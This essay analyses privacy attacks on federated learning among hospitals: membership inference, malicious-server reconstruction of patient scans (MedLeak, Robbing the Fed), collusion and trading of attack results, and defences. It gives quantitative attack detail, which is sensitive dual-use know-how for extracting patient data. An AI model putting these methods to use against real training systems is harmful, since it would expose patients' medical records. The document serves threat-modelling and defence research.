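Poor coverage makes an attack less accurate, but it may not protect the patient. Suppose a specialist clinic trains a model on 500 people with a rare lung disease, and the public X-rays include only three such people. The clinic's model would be fairly confident about the X-ray of a patient with the disease who was not in the training set, because it was trained on hundreds like it. The outsider's shadow models, trained on the public X-rays, would be less confident, so the attack could mistake that patient for a member.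 RMIA's comparison with other records would not correct this if those records were mostly ordinary X-rays, because the gap in confidence between the clinic's model and the shadow models would be much larger for the rare disease.

The attacker might then wrongly conclude that someone took part in a study of a disease, which could also harm that person. Ben Glocker, another of the audit's researchers, told Ntumba that membership reveals most when a model is trained on data from a single hospital or from patients with a particular disease. An outsider would also have the most trouble finding matched data for these models.

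Rare patients may still be easier to attack than ordinary ones, because training on an unusual record changes the model's confidence more. In the earlier example, the gap was 4 points and the outsider's threshold was 2 points too low. If the threshold were only 1 point too low, the false-alarm rate would fall from 50% to 16%, and the attack would still find nearly every member. For an ordinary patient with a gap of half a point, the same 1-point error would make the attack useless. Whether rare patients are easier to attack therefore depends on whether the gap or the error grows faster as patients become rarer, and the audit measured only the gap.

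## Reconstructing scans in hospital federated learning with public images

In membership inference, another hospital's X-rays are a doubtful substitute for the target hospital's own because the attacker trains shadow models on them. Some attacks on federated learning depend much less on public images. *MedLeak* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a malicious server that adds two layers to the front of the shared model before sending it to the hospitals. When a hospital trains the altered model as usual and returns its update, the server can extract near-perfect copies of many of that hospital's scans. The server uses auxiliary images only to choose a set of brightness levels.

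### Sorting images by brightness

The method comes from *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021). When a layer connects directly to an image's pixels, its gradient contains the image multiplied by a number the server can work out. The server can therefore recover the image from the update if the hospital trained on only one, but if it trained on 400, the gradient normally gives only a weighted sum of them all.

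The added layers split up this sum by sorting the images into bins according to a simple statistic, usually average brightness. The server can then calculate what each bin contributed to the update. It recovers a copy of any image that is alone in its bin, but only a blend of images that share a bin.

Ideally, each bin is equally likely to receive an image. To place the bins this way, the server needs to know how brightness varies across the hospital's scans, but not what the scans look like. If the public images match the scans' brightness poorly, some bins receive too many images, but the server still recovers exactly any image that is alone in its bin. In learned inversion, by contrast, a poor match can distort the reconstruction. A scan of a rare disease is therefore as easy to recover as any other if few scans share its brightness.

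Estimating how one number varies takes little data. Fowl and colleagues got a close estimate from 0.1% of ImageNet, or about 1,300 images. They also tried using no data, assuming instead that brightness follows a bell curve. With 128 bins and 64 photographs, 66% of the photographs were identifiable, meaning the reconstruction was closer to the original than to any validation image of the same class. Equally likely bins would leave 61% of the photographs alone in their bins, so the crude assumption was good enough. A blend of photographs can also count as identifiable if it mostly resembles one of them. A different statistic with a better-fitting curve raised the figure to 80%.

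### What a poor match costs

Suppose a hospital trains on 400 X-rays and the server has 1,000 equally likely bins. An X-ray is alone if the other 399 all miss its bin, which has a probability of

(1 − 1/1,000)^399 ≈ 0.67

The server would recover about 268 X-rays. If the hospital's X-rays vary less in brightness than the public ones and spread evenly over only 500 of the bins, the probability falls to (1 − 1/500)^399 ≈ 0.45, and the server would recover about 180.

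The hospital's X-rays might instead be brighter on average. If brightness follows a bell curve of the same width in both sets, a difference of one standard deviation lowers the probability from 0.67 to about 0.49, and a difference of two lowers it to about 0.24. The server can compensate for a poor match by adding bins. In the first example, doubling the total to 2,000 would put 1,000 bins in the right range and restore the probability to 0.67.

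These figures are higher than those in *Robbing the Fed*, which predicts that 156 bins would recover just over half of a batch of 64. Its formula treats every way of dividing the images among the bins as equally likely. If each image instead falls into a bin independently, the predicted share rises to 67%.

### Results on medical images and text

Shi and colleagues simulated five hospitals, one of which was the victim. The server sent the other four a version of the added layers that contributed nothing to the update. Secure aggregation then failed to hide the victim's contribution, because the sum contained no one else's. An image counted as recovered if its PSNR was above 20 and its SSIM above 0.9. The table gives the share recovered:

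| Images in the victim's update | Chest X-rays, 28 × 28 pixels | Chest X-rays, 224 × 224 pixels | Brain scans, 224 × 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 95.1% | 96.2% |
| 300 | 95.7% | 88.0% | 84.5% |
| 500 | 96.4% | 81.0% | 79.6% |

The average SSIM was 0.99 in every test, and no test took more than 10 seconds. A classifier fine-tuned to detect COVID-19 was 91.2% accurate on recovered X-rays and 95.0% on the originals.

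For text, the added layers sort the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent words. The test used medical abstracts rather than hospital notes, with each abstract cut to 200 words. The server recovered 94% of the texts in a batch of 20 and 76% in a batch of 100. A text counted as recovered if fewer than 5% of its words were wrong, and the average error among recovered texts was below 0.6%.

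Chang, Liu and colleagues ran a similar experiment for *The Anatomy of Healthcare AI Security and Privacy Research*, a survey of the field. Five hospitals each trained on their own 400 scans for five passes. The server attacked one hospital in the first round and could see that hospital's individual update because there was no secure aggregation.

| Private images | Recovered | MSE | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
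| Chest X-rays | 308 of 400 | 0.000059 | 97.2 |
| Brain scans | 239 of 400 | 0.000084 | 94.6 |

The two quality measures seem to disagree. For pixel values between 0 and 1, an MSE of 0.000059 corresponds to a PSNR of about 42, far below 97. Averaging probably explains the gap, because near-perfect copies have very high PSNRs that raise the mean, while a few noisier copies account for most of the MSE. Fowl and colleagues warn that average PSNR favours successful reconstructions in this way. The MSEs are also too low to include the failed images, so both measures describe only the successful copies.

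If every failure came from scans sharing a bin, the X-ray result is consistent with about 1,500 equally likely bins and the brain result with about 800. Chang and colleagues do not report how many bins they used. If they used the same number in both tests, the brain scans were about twice as crowded, perhaps because their brightness varied less than the server had estimated.

### Are suitable public images "trivial" to find?

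Shi and colleagues assume that the server has auxiliary data that represents the victim's data well, and say that public chest X-rays and medical texts make this "trivial". Their experiments do not test this claim, because the auxiliary data was a random 10% of each dataset's training set and the victim's images came from the same dataset's test set. The two sets did not overlap, but their distributions were nearly identical. Chang and colleagues also assume that the server can collect similar public images, but do not specify where the ones they used came from.

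*MedLeak* comes closest to testing mismatch in an experiment where the victim held only COVID-19 X-rays, only other X-rays, or both. The attack worked equally well in all three cases, but all the X-rays came from one dataset. Shi and colleagues also did not vary the size of the auxiliary set. For brain scans, 10% was only about 570 images, so a small set is enough when the match is close.

The claim is probably right for this attack, but the argument for it is weak. Shi and colleagues point out that scans have a similar format and common anatomy, but the bins depend on brightness, which can differ between hospitals even when the anatomy is the same because of exposure, cropping and black borders. A better argument is that the server needs only a rough brightness curve and can use extra bins to compensate for the error. A direct test would place the bins using one hospital's X-rays and attack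 another's.

The claim does not extend to attacks that use auxiliary data for more than placing bins. *Scale-MIA* (2023), which has the same first author as *MedLeak*, describes an attack that alters the weights of existing layers instead of adding new ones. The attack sorts compressed versions of the images, then reconstructs the images with a decoder trained on auxiliary data. With CIFAR-10 as the private data, cutting the auxiliary set from 50,000 images to 500 hardly changed the share of images recovered and slightly lowered the PSNR.

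A change of content mattered much more. The server had 500 photographs of monarch butterflies and attacked either another kind of butterfly or frogs. Here an image counted as recovered if its PSNR was above 18:

| Images in the update | Other butterflies recovered | Frogs recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.5% | 70.3% |
| 64 | 91.9% | 64.7% |
| 256 | 79.3% | 46.8% |

The decoder probably caused most of the difference, since almost 30% of the frog reconstructions failed even with only 16 images, when few should share a bin. The bins also seem to have fitted the frogs somewhat worse, because the success rate fell by a third for frogs and a fifth for butterflies when the number of images rose from 16 to 256. *MedLeak* has no decoder, so only losses from poorly fitted bins would affect it.

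### Would a hospital notice the altered model?

The most obvious weakness of *MedLeak* is that it changes the model's architecture. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) objects that participants agree on the architecture beforehand, so they would easily notice new layers. *Scale-MIA* also calls added layers too suspicious. The attack may fail even if nobody is looking for it. *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) points out that when a participant loads weights into its own copy of the model, standard software either reports an error or ignores layers that the copy lacks.

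The added layers would also be very large. For a grey image of 224 × 224 pixels, 1,000 bins require about 50 million weights in the first layer alone, more than four times as many as in all of ResNet-18. A server that adds bins to compensate for poorly matched public images therefore makes its change to the model easier to see.

Fowl and colleagues answer that the server often chooses the architecture. If it also supplies the code, a hospital has no earlier version to compare with the altered one. The objection is therefore strong for hospitals that have agreed on and installed their own copy of the model, but weaker for those that run whatever a service provider sends. Chang and colleagues surveyed 106 American healthcare workers, who rated cybercriminals and cloud providers as the most able to access a model's weights or architecture. However, fewer than 1% of them were IT administrators,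 so the ratings are weak evidence of how well hospitals could check a provider's model.

Hospitals could also inspect the weights. Shi and colleagues recommend this, but argue that an attack in the first round would be hard to spot because all the weights are still random. This argument is weak for *MedLeak*, because the added layers repeat the same values many times and do not look random. Fowl and colleagues accept that a check for repetition would catch the basic attack, but expect that a server could disguise the pattern. Hospitals could also expose *MedLeak* by comparing their copies of the weights, because the victim receives different weights from everyone else.

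Detection tests mostly favour the defenders, though the result depends on the check used. Carletti and colleagues report that participants can detect four newer attacks that keep the architecture unchanged, including *Scale-MIA*, from improbable patterns in the weights or unusual changes in the loss and gradients. However, when Wang and Li tried an existing measure of whether one image dominates the gradient, it missed the attack from *Robbing the Fed* even though the altered layer was conspicuous.

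Shi and colleagues suggest that hospitals could fill the bins with decoy images, a defence that does not require detecting the attack. In the earlier example, adding 1,600 decoys to the 400 X-rays would lower the chance that an X-ray is alone in its bin from 0.67 to about 0.14. They did not test this, and the decoys might make the trained model worse. Even a large batch does not give complete protection, since Fowl and colleagues used a two-bin variant to copy one photograph from an update averaged over 16,384.

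### Batch normalisation

Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values by their mean and variance in the current batch and keeps running averages of both. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) showed in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* that some earlier gradient inversion attacks fail because they assume these averages stay fixed. The averages change in real training, so the attacks' search compares the observed update with the wrong calculation.

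Hatamizadeh and colleagues built an attack that estimates the changing averages, and tested it on chest X-rays in nine simulated hospitals. The attack started its search from the average image in ChestX-ray14, a different public dataset from the one that supplied the private X-rays. Only the hospital that trained on a single image leaked more than this average already revealed. They concluded that earlier work had probably exaggerated the risk.

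This conclusion applies to an honest-but-curious server that searches for images. *MedLeak* instead calculates the images with a formula from layers in front of the rest of the network, so the server does not have to reproduce the hospital's training. Fowl and colleagues explain that the bins work with any later layers, as long as some gradient reaches the bins. Shi and colleagues did not test batch normalisation specifically, but when they varied the number of local training passes from one to nine, the attack's performance dropped only slightly. In Hatamizadeh and colleagues' tests, by contrast, more local training steps made reconstruction much harder.

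### Adding noise

Differential privacy does not depend on recognising the attack, but neither hospital experiment tested it. Chang and colleagues list it as a defence but say newer attacks can get around it. Fowl and colleagues argue that stopping their attack takes a lot of noise, because a reconstructed image with the wrong overall brightness may still be recognisable.

*Scale-MIA* reports that noise barely reduced the attack's success. With 64 CIFAR-10 images in the update, the attack recovered 92.5% of them when participants used DP-SGD with ε = 1, compared with 93.3% without it. If the privacy guarantee for ε = 1 covered the update, leaving an image out could raise the attack's failure rate on that image by at most a factor of about 2.7, from 7.5% to 20%. The attack would then have to produce good copies of 80% of images that were never in the update. That is very implausible, so the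 stated ε probably does not describe the update's actual protection.

By contrast, Ziller and colleagues found that a privacy guarantee as weak as an ε of a billion stopped their realistic attacker, who could also alter the model but had no similar images. A server with public X-rays could train a network to remove noise from copies of them, much as GUIDE repairs bad reconstructions. The public X-rays would have to resemble the hospital's in content as well as brightness, so differences between hospitals would matter more than they do for placing bins.

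## Whether colluding participants can obtain the data

A hospital that takes part in joint training already has scans labelled for the same task as the victim's, so it may be a better source of auxiliary data than any public dataset. Collusion can take three forms. Participants can pool their own records, which provides real records from other hospitals. A server can work with one or more participants, mainly to get a clearer view of one hospital's update. Attackers can also trade the results of their attacks, which gives them imperfect copies of the victim's records or of its model.

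### What participants already have

*Robust and Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a hospital that has too few lung-cancer patients to train an accurate detector, so it trains one jointly with other hospitals. All of them need CT scans with the same kind of label. Participants usually have the same features for different records and agree on one task and one model architecture (Nguyen, Thai and colleagues, 2022, *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning*). A participant therefore knows the label list and input format, which an outsider with a public dataset may have to guess.

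The hospitals' scanners, patients and diagnostic habits still differ. Truex, Liu and colleagues (2018) argue in *Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning as a Service* that joint training favours such differences, because parties with statistically identical data would gain no accuracy by combining their models. Three independent models that are right 75%, 80% and 70% of the time, however, would be right 84.5% of the time by majority vote. But they overlook the size of the datasets. The hospital with too few lung-cancer patients would benefit from more patients exactly like its own, so participants' data may match closely or poorly depending on why they joined.

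Suppose five hospitals with 400 X-rays each train a model together, and one of them is the victim. After each round, every hospital receives the new shared model and can work out the average update from how the model changed. Colluding hospitals can then subtract their own updates, which leaves the sum of everyone else's:

| Colluding hospitals | X-rays they hold | X-rays behind the remaining sum | Victim's share of that sum |
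|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 1,600 | 25% |
| 2 | 800 | 1,200 | 33% |
| 3 | 1,200 | 800 | 50% |
| 4 | 1,600 | 400 | 100% |

With 100 images, Hoefler and colleagues' inverter did slightly better than guessing the average image, and a single hostile hospital already has more images than that. Accomplices add X-rays from other scanners, but they may help the attacker more by subtracting their own updates from the aggregate. Four colluding hospitals can isolate the fifth's update this way without help from the server.

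How much the extra records help depends on the data. Truex and colleagues varied the number of shadow records in attacks on simple classifiers. Attack accuracy levelled off at about 700 records on one shopping dataset, but kept rising on CIFAR-10 and on a version of the shopping dataset with more classes. Going from 400 X-rays to 1,600 could therefore help a lot or hardly at all.

Participants also know which of their own records are members, because they supplied them. A hospital that trains on 200 of its X-rays and holds back the other 200 has labelled members and non-members for the real target model, so it can set a threshold without shadow models. With 200 non-members, the lowest nonzero false-positive rate it can measure is 0.5%. Four hospitals doing the same would together have 800 non-members and could measure a rate as low as 0.125%. However, the threshold would be based on their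 own patients' records and could be wrong for the victim's patients.

### Attacks by participants

In Truex and colleagues' experiments, three parties each trained their own model and averaged the predictions. One of the parties, the insider, saw each prediction separately and tried to work out which of the other two had trained on a given record. For comparison, Truex and colleagues give the results of an outsider's membership attack on a single model with one owner. Guessing would be right half the time in both attacks. The results for decision trees were:

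| Dataset | Outsider's precision | Insider's precision | Outsider's accuracy | Insider's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 55.5% | 73.3% | 59.9% | 69.3% |
| MNIST | 56.7% | 68.5% | 61.8% | 68.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.9% | 82.0% | 90.4% | 82.1% |
| Purchases-10 (shopping records) | 73.9% | 74.4% | 82.3% | 74.3% |

The outsider had to decide whether a record was a member at all, while the insider started with a member and decided which party it belonged to. The insider's advantage on the census records and digits therefore doesn't mean that it found more members. The results do show that a party can't rely on the presence of other parties to hide which records are its own. The insider did better when the other two parties' data differed more, and such differences can also be a reason to train jointly.

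Guo and colleagues cite 2019 work that inferred membership and other features of the training data from shared gradients, which are closer to what participants exchange in federated learning today. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside*, went further and tried to reconstruct images. Their attacker is one participant acting alone in a group of ten training a classifier of digits or clothing. The attacker calculates the average update from two successive shared models, then uses a pretrained autoencoder to search for images that would produce that update. Encrypting the individual updates does not stop this, because the attacker uses the shared model that everyone receives.

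The attacker also sends harmful updates, because a model that has learned less tends to leak more. Reversing the sign of its own update generally gave the best reconstructions, but cut the digit classifier's accuracy from 81.4% to 48.1%, a drop the other participants would probably notice. Noise added for differential privacy also slowed learning, and in the first 20 rounds it made the reconstructions more accurate. Yue and colleagues expect the attack to work less well with more participants, because the attacker then has to separate more people's images.

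Chen and Liu (2025), in *Gradient Inversion Transcript*, come closer to using one participant's records as auxiliary data against another. Their attacker takes over one participant's connection, feeds in data, and records the resulting gradients. The attacker then trains an inverter on these pairs and applies it to other participants' gradients. Chen and Liu say that differences between participants' data pose a difficulty, but report that their method handles them better than earlier methods. The attack requires access to each participant's separate gradient, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent.

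Some attacks by participants don't need similar data. *A Data-Free Membership Inference Attack on Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) considers two companies that train a model on images of computer chips, with 50 labelled images each. The attacker has known layouts of standard chip components instead of similar images, and a manufacturer's design kit might supply these layouts. The medical equivalent would be useful reference material other than a collection of scans.

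These experiments all have one attacker. *ERIS* (2026) varies the number of colluders, in a system that splits each update into pieces and sends each piece to a different party to be added up. If there are *A* pieces, colluders see *A*_c of them, and each participant shares a fraction *p* of its values, the limit on leakage grows in proportion to

*p* · *A*_c / *A*

With 50 pieces, the limit for ten colluders would be ten times the limit for one. In tests, membership inference became smoothly more accurate as the number of colluders rose, but even when half of the participants colluded, it was less accurate than against ordinary federated learning. This is reassuring about the system, but some reduction was likely, because in ordinary federated learning the server receives every update in full. The colluders pooled pieces of updates rather than records, so the tests do not measure the value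 of better auxiliary data.

### A server with accomplices

Secure aggregation shows the server only a sum, but the server often chooses who contributes to it. Nguyen and colleagues describe a server that selects the victim and a group *C* of accomplices for the same round. The accomplices tell the server their own models, and the server computes

*x*_victim = *S* − Σ_{u in C} *x*_u

where *S* is the sum from secure aggregation and *x*_u is accomplice *u*'s model. The accomplices may be fake participants that the server created. Fake participants make the subtraction possible but bring no records, whereas a real hospital provides both.

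The server can approximate the same result without accomplices. It selects the victim and some honest participants in one round, then only the same honest participants in the next. If the shared model has nearly stopped changing, the honest participants' contributions will be similar both times, so the difference between the two sums is close to the victim's model. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 50 participants, each with about 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Membership inference on the approximate model was right 74.3% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The attack used shadow models trained on data from the same distribution, so the server still needed good auxiliary data.

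A server can also share information with malicious participants. In *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering* (2023), it tells them which rounds the victim joined and gives them the victim's own model. The victim's text influences that model more than the shared one, where averaging dilutes its effect.

Many secure aggregation protocols are designed to protect participants' data against a limited number of colluders. The scheme in *On the Fundamental Limits of Hierarchical Secure Aggregation with Dropout and Collusion* (2026) guarantees that a server with up to *T* accomplices learns nothing about the honest participants beyond the total. *An Efficient and Multi-private Key Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2023) offers similar protection against the server and up to *N* − 2 of the *N* participants. No protocol that reveals the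 exact total can tolerate more colluders. *Efficient Sparse Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) explains that if all but one of the participants collude, they can deduce the last one's contribution from the total and their own contributions.

For the five hospitals, a limit of *N* − 2 means that a server colluding with three of them would still obtain only the sum of the other two hospitals' updates. Summing the updates may not protect the images much. In the earlier example with 1,000 brightness bins, *MedLeak* would recover about 67% of one hospital's 400 images and about 45% of two hospitals' 800.

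The limit also has to hold in every round. If a system has 50 participants but uses only six at a time, a server needs only five accomplices to isolate a victim. To prevent this, Nguyen and colleagues propose selecting participants at random in a way that participants can verify. If the draw is fair, the chance that a given round consists of the victim and those five accomplices is about 1 in 16 million.

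Collusion also weakens differential privacy if the participants each add part of the noise, because colluders can subtract their own part. Suppose *N* participants share the noise equally and *t* of them collude. To leave enough noise after the subtraction, everyone has to add more, and the total variance grows by a factor of

*N* / (*N* − *t*)

With 100 participants, planning for 50 colluders doubles the variance of the noise, and planning for 99 multiplies it by 100. *Enhancing Cryptographic Collaborative Learning with Differential Privacy* (2026) measured the resulting loss of accuracy on images of digits and clothing. Compared with adding the noise centrally, planning for 50 colluders lowered accuracy by up to 8.5 percentage points, and planning for 99 lowered it by more than 70 points when ε was 1.

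### Trading the results of attacks

Attackers with different aims may be able to use each other's data. An attacker looking for inputs that fool a model sends it many queries and normally discards most of the answers. Duddu and colleagues point out that a second attacker could use those answers to train a shadow model, so the two could share the cost or one could sell the answers to the other.

They also tested a trade in reconstructed records. One attacker sees gradients during federated learning and reconstructs some of the training images. A second attacker uses the reconstructions to replace 25%, 50% or 75% of an auxiliary dataset that had no overlap with the training set. The second attacker then tries to infer membership, a person's sensitive attribute, or the ratio of men to women in the training set. Duddu and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for the membership tests, and two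 face datasets, CelebA and UTKFace, for the others:

| Attack | Measure | 0% replaced | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership, first dataset | TPR at 1% FPR | 1.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 2.1% |
| Membership, second dataset | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| Sensitive attribute, CelebA | AUC | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Sensitive attribute, UTKFace | AUC | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
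| Sex ratio, CelebA | Accuracy | 63% | 81% | 83% | 88% |
| Sex ratio, UTKFace | Accuracy | 60% | 73% | 73% | 75% |

The gains in membership inference are small. In a test with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the attack on the first dataset found 15 members at the start and 35 at its best, along with about 10 false alarms. If only 1% of candidates were members, about 3% of the people it flagged at its best would be members. On the second dataset, it found 25 to 28 members, a range too narrow to show any effect.

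Duddu and colleagues suggest that extra member-like records stop helping after a few hundred, while errors in the reconstructions keep accumulating. The shadow models would then learn from a growing number of slightly wrong images. The accumulation of errors is plausible, but a limit of a few hundred records fits the numbers poorly. The shadow models drew on 15,000 records, so if the percentages refer to that set, even 25% is 3,750 reconstructions, and the attack on the first dataset kept improving beyond that point. The fall from 35 members to 21 could also be partly due to chance. Repeating the test with the original images in place of the reconstructions would show whether errors cause the decline.

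The sex-ratio results look much stronger, and they did not reverse. The attacker had to decide whether the training set had equal numbers of men and women or a 90 to 10 split. A blurred or distorted face can still show whether the person is a man or a woman, so reconstruction errors probably matter less for this task than for membership inference.

But an attacker with these reconstructions may not need the attack to learn the sex ratio. If the reconstructions are a random sample of the training set and the faces are clear enough, the attacker can count the men and women. Counting 20 faces would distinguish an even split from a 90-to-10 split about 98% of the time, compared with 88% for the attack with 75% of its data replaced. An attacker who can sell reconstructed patient scans has already caused more harm than the buyer would by learning the patients' sex ratio.

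Trading copies of the model helped more than trading records. Duddu and colleagues asked an attacker to tell whether a CelebA training set had a ratio of 45 to 55 or the reverse. The attacker was right 70% of the time using independently trained shadow models, and 98% to 99% of the time using shadow models trained to imitate the target's outputs. The queries came from the same dataset as the target's training data, so the result does not show how well the method works with another hospital's images. It suggests that a log of queries and outputs can be worth buying even if it contains no private records.

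### When collusion adds something to a public download

Collusion helps an attack most when it needs closely matched data that nobody has published. In the earlier example of a rare lung disease, the public X-rays included only three patients, but another clinic in the same study might have hundreds, with the same labels. A participant can also calibrate a membership threshold on the real target model. Even with hundreds of thousands of public X-rays, an outsider can't do this without knowing which records the model did and did not train on.

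Collusion adds little when the attack needs only a rough idea of the data, as *MedLeak* does. *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* (2025) reports a membership attack that also works without matched data. In the system it studies, participants share knowledge through a public dataset. The server built reference models using CIFAR-100 as the public data and successfully attacked participants who had trained on CIFAR-10. The attack was weaker when participants' label mixes were very uneven.

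Duddu and colleagues add that an attacker who already has the whole training set doesn't need a colluder's copies of it, and an attacker who has part of it needs them less. Similarly, an attacker who has the target's weights doesn't need a stolen copy of the model. A participant in ordinary federated learning receives the weights every round, so it would mainly want a colluder's records or updates.

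Contracts can deter participants from attacking each other, but can't remove their access to suitable data. A hospital doesn't need anyone's permission to keep its own X-rays, and the other participants can't see how it uses them. The threat of penalties may deter the hospital, but is less likely to deter an intruder in its network. A data-use agreement can make pooling riskier by forbidding hospitals to share patient records, but colluders could still exchange updates, shadow models or thresholds without sharing any scans.

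Vetting participants hinders subtraction more than it hinders access to auxiliary data. An attacker can add many fake participants to an app that anyone can install, but none to a group that admits only five known hospitals. An approved hospital may still be curious about the others' data, though, or somebody may use an approved person's account, as in the UK Biobank breach.

### Should a threat model assume access?

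The best argument for assuming that an attacker can get auxiliary data is that any participant that turns hostile already has data for the right task, so no conspiracy is needed. Yue and colleagues also argue that a hostile participant is easier to introduce and harder to detect than a compromised server, because servers usually run in controlled environments.

Most arguments that collusion is impractical concern larger coalitions. *United We Defend* (2026) notes that in the standard protocol participants communicate only with the server, so colluders would have to arrange a separate channel. *XFED* (2026) estimates that an attacker would need about 200,000 devices in a system with a million participants, and argues that breaking into several secure networks is extremely difficult and that coordinated attacks would be easy to detect. These objections are convincing for the attacks that *XFED*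 studies, which need many participants to ruin the shared model. They are much weaker when an attacker wants auxiliary data, because one participant can supply it without sending unusual updates.

*Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (2026) assumes that participants may collude but the server will not, because large, regulated organisations tend to run servers while participants may be anonymous. This reasoning suits a phone app better than a group of hospitals, where every participant is also a named, regulated organisation. It also doesn't rule out a server breach.

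Assuming too much has a drawback, as the 70-point loss of accuracy shows. For a model trained by a few hospitals, a reasonable starting point is to assume one hostile participant with a few hundred scans from its own site and whatever it can download. Researchers could test that threat by building the attack with one hospital's 400 scans and trying it on another hospital's scans, instead of splitting one dataset at random.

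Secure aggregation can't hide a hospital's update from the other hospitals if they all collude. A hospital that thinks they might would have to add enough noise on its own to protect its patients, or stay out of the joint training.
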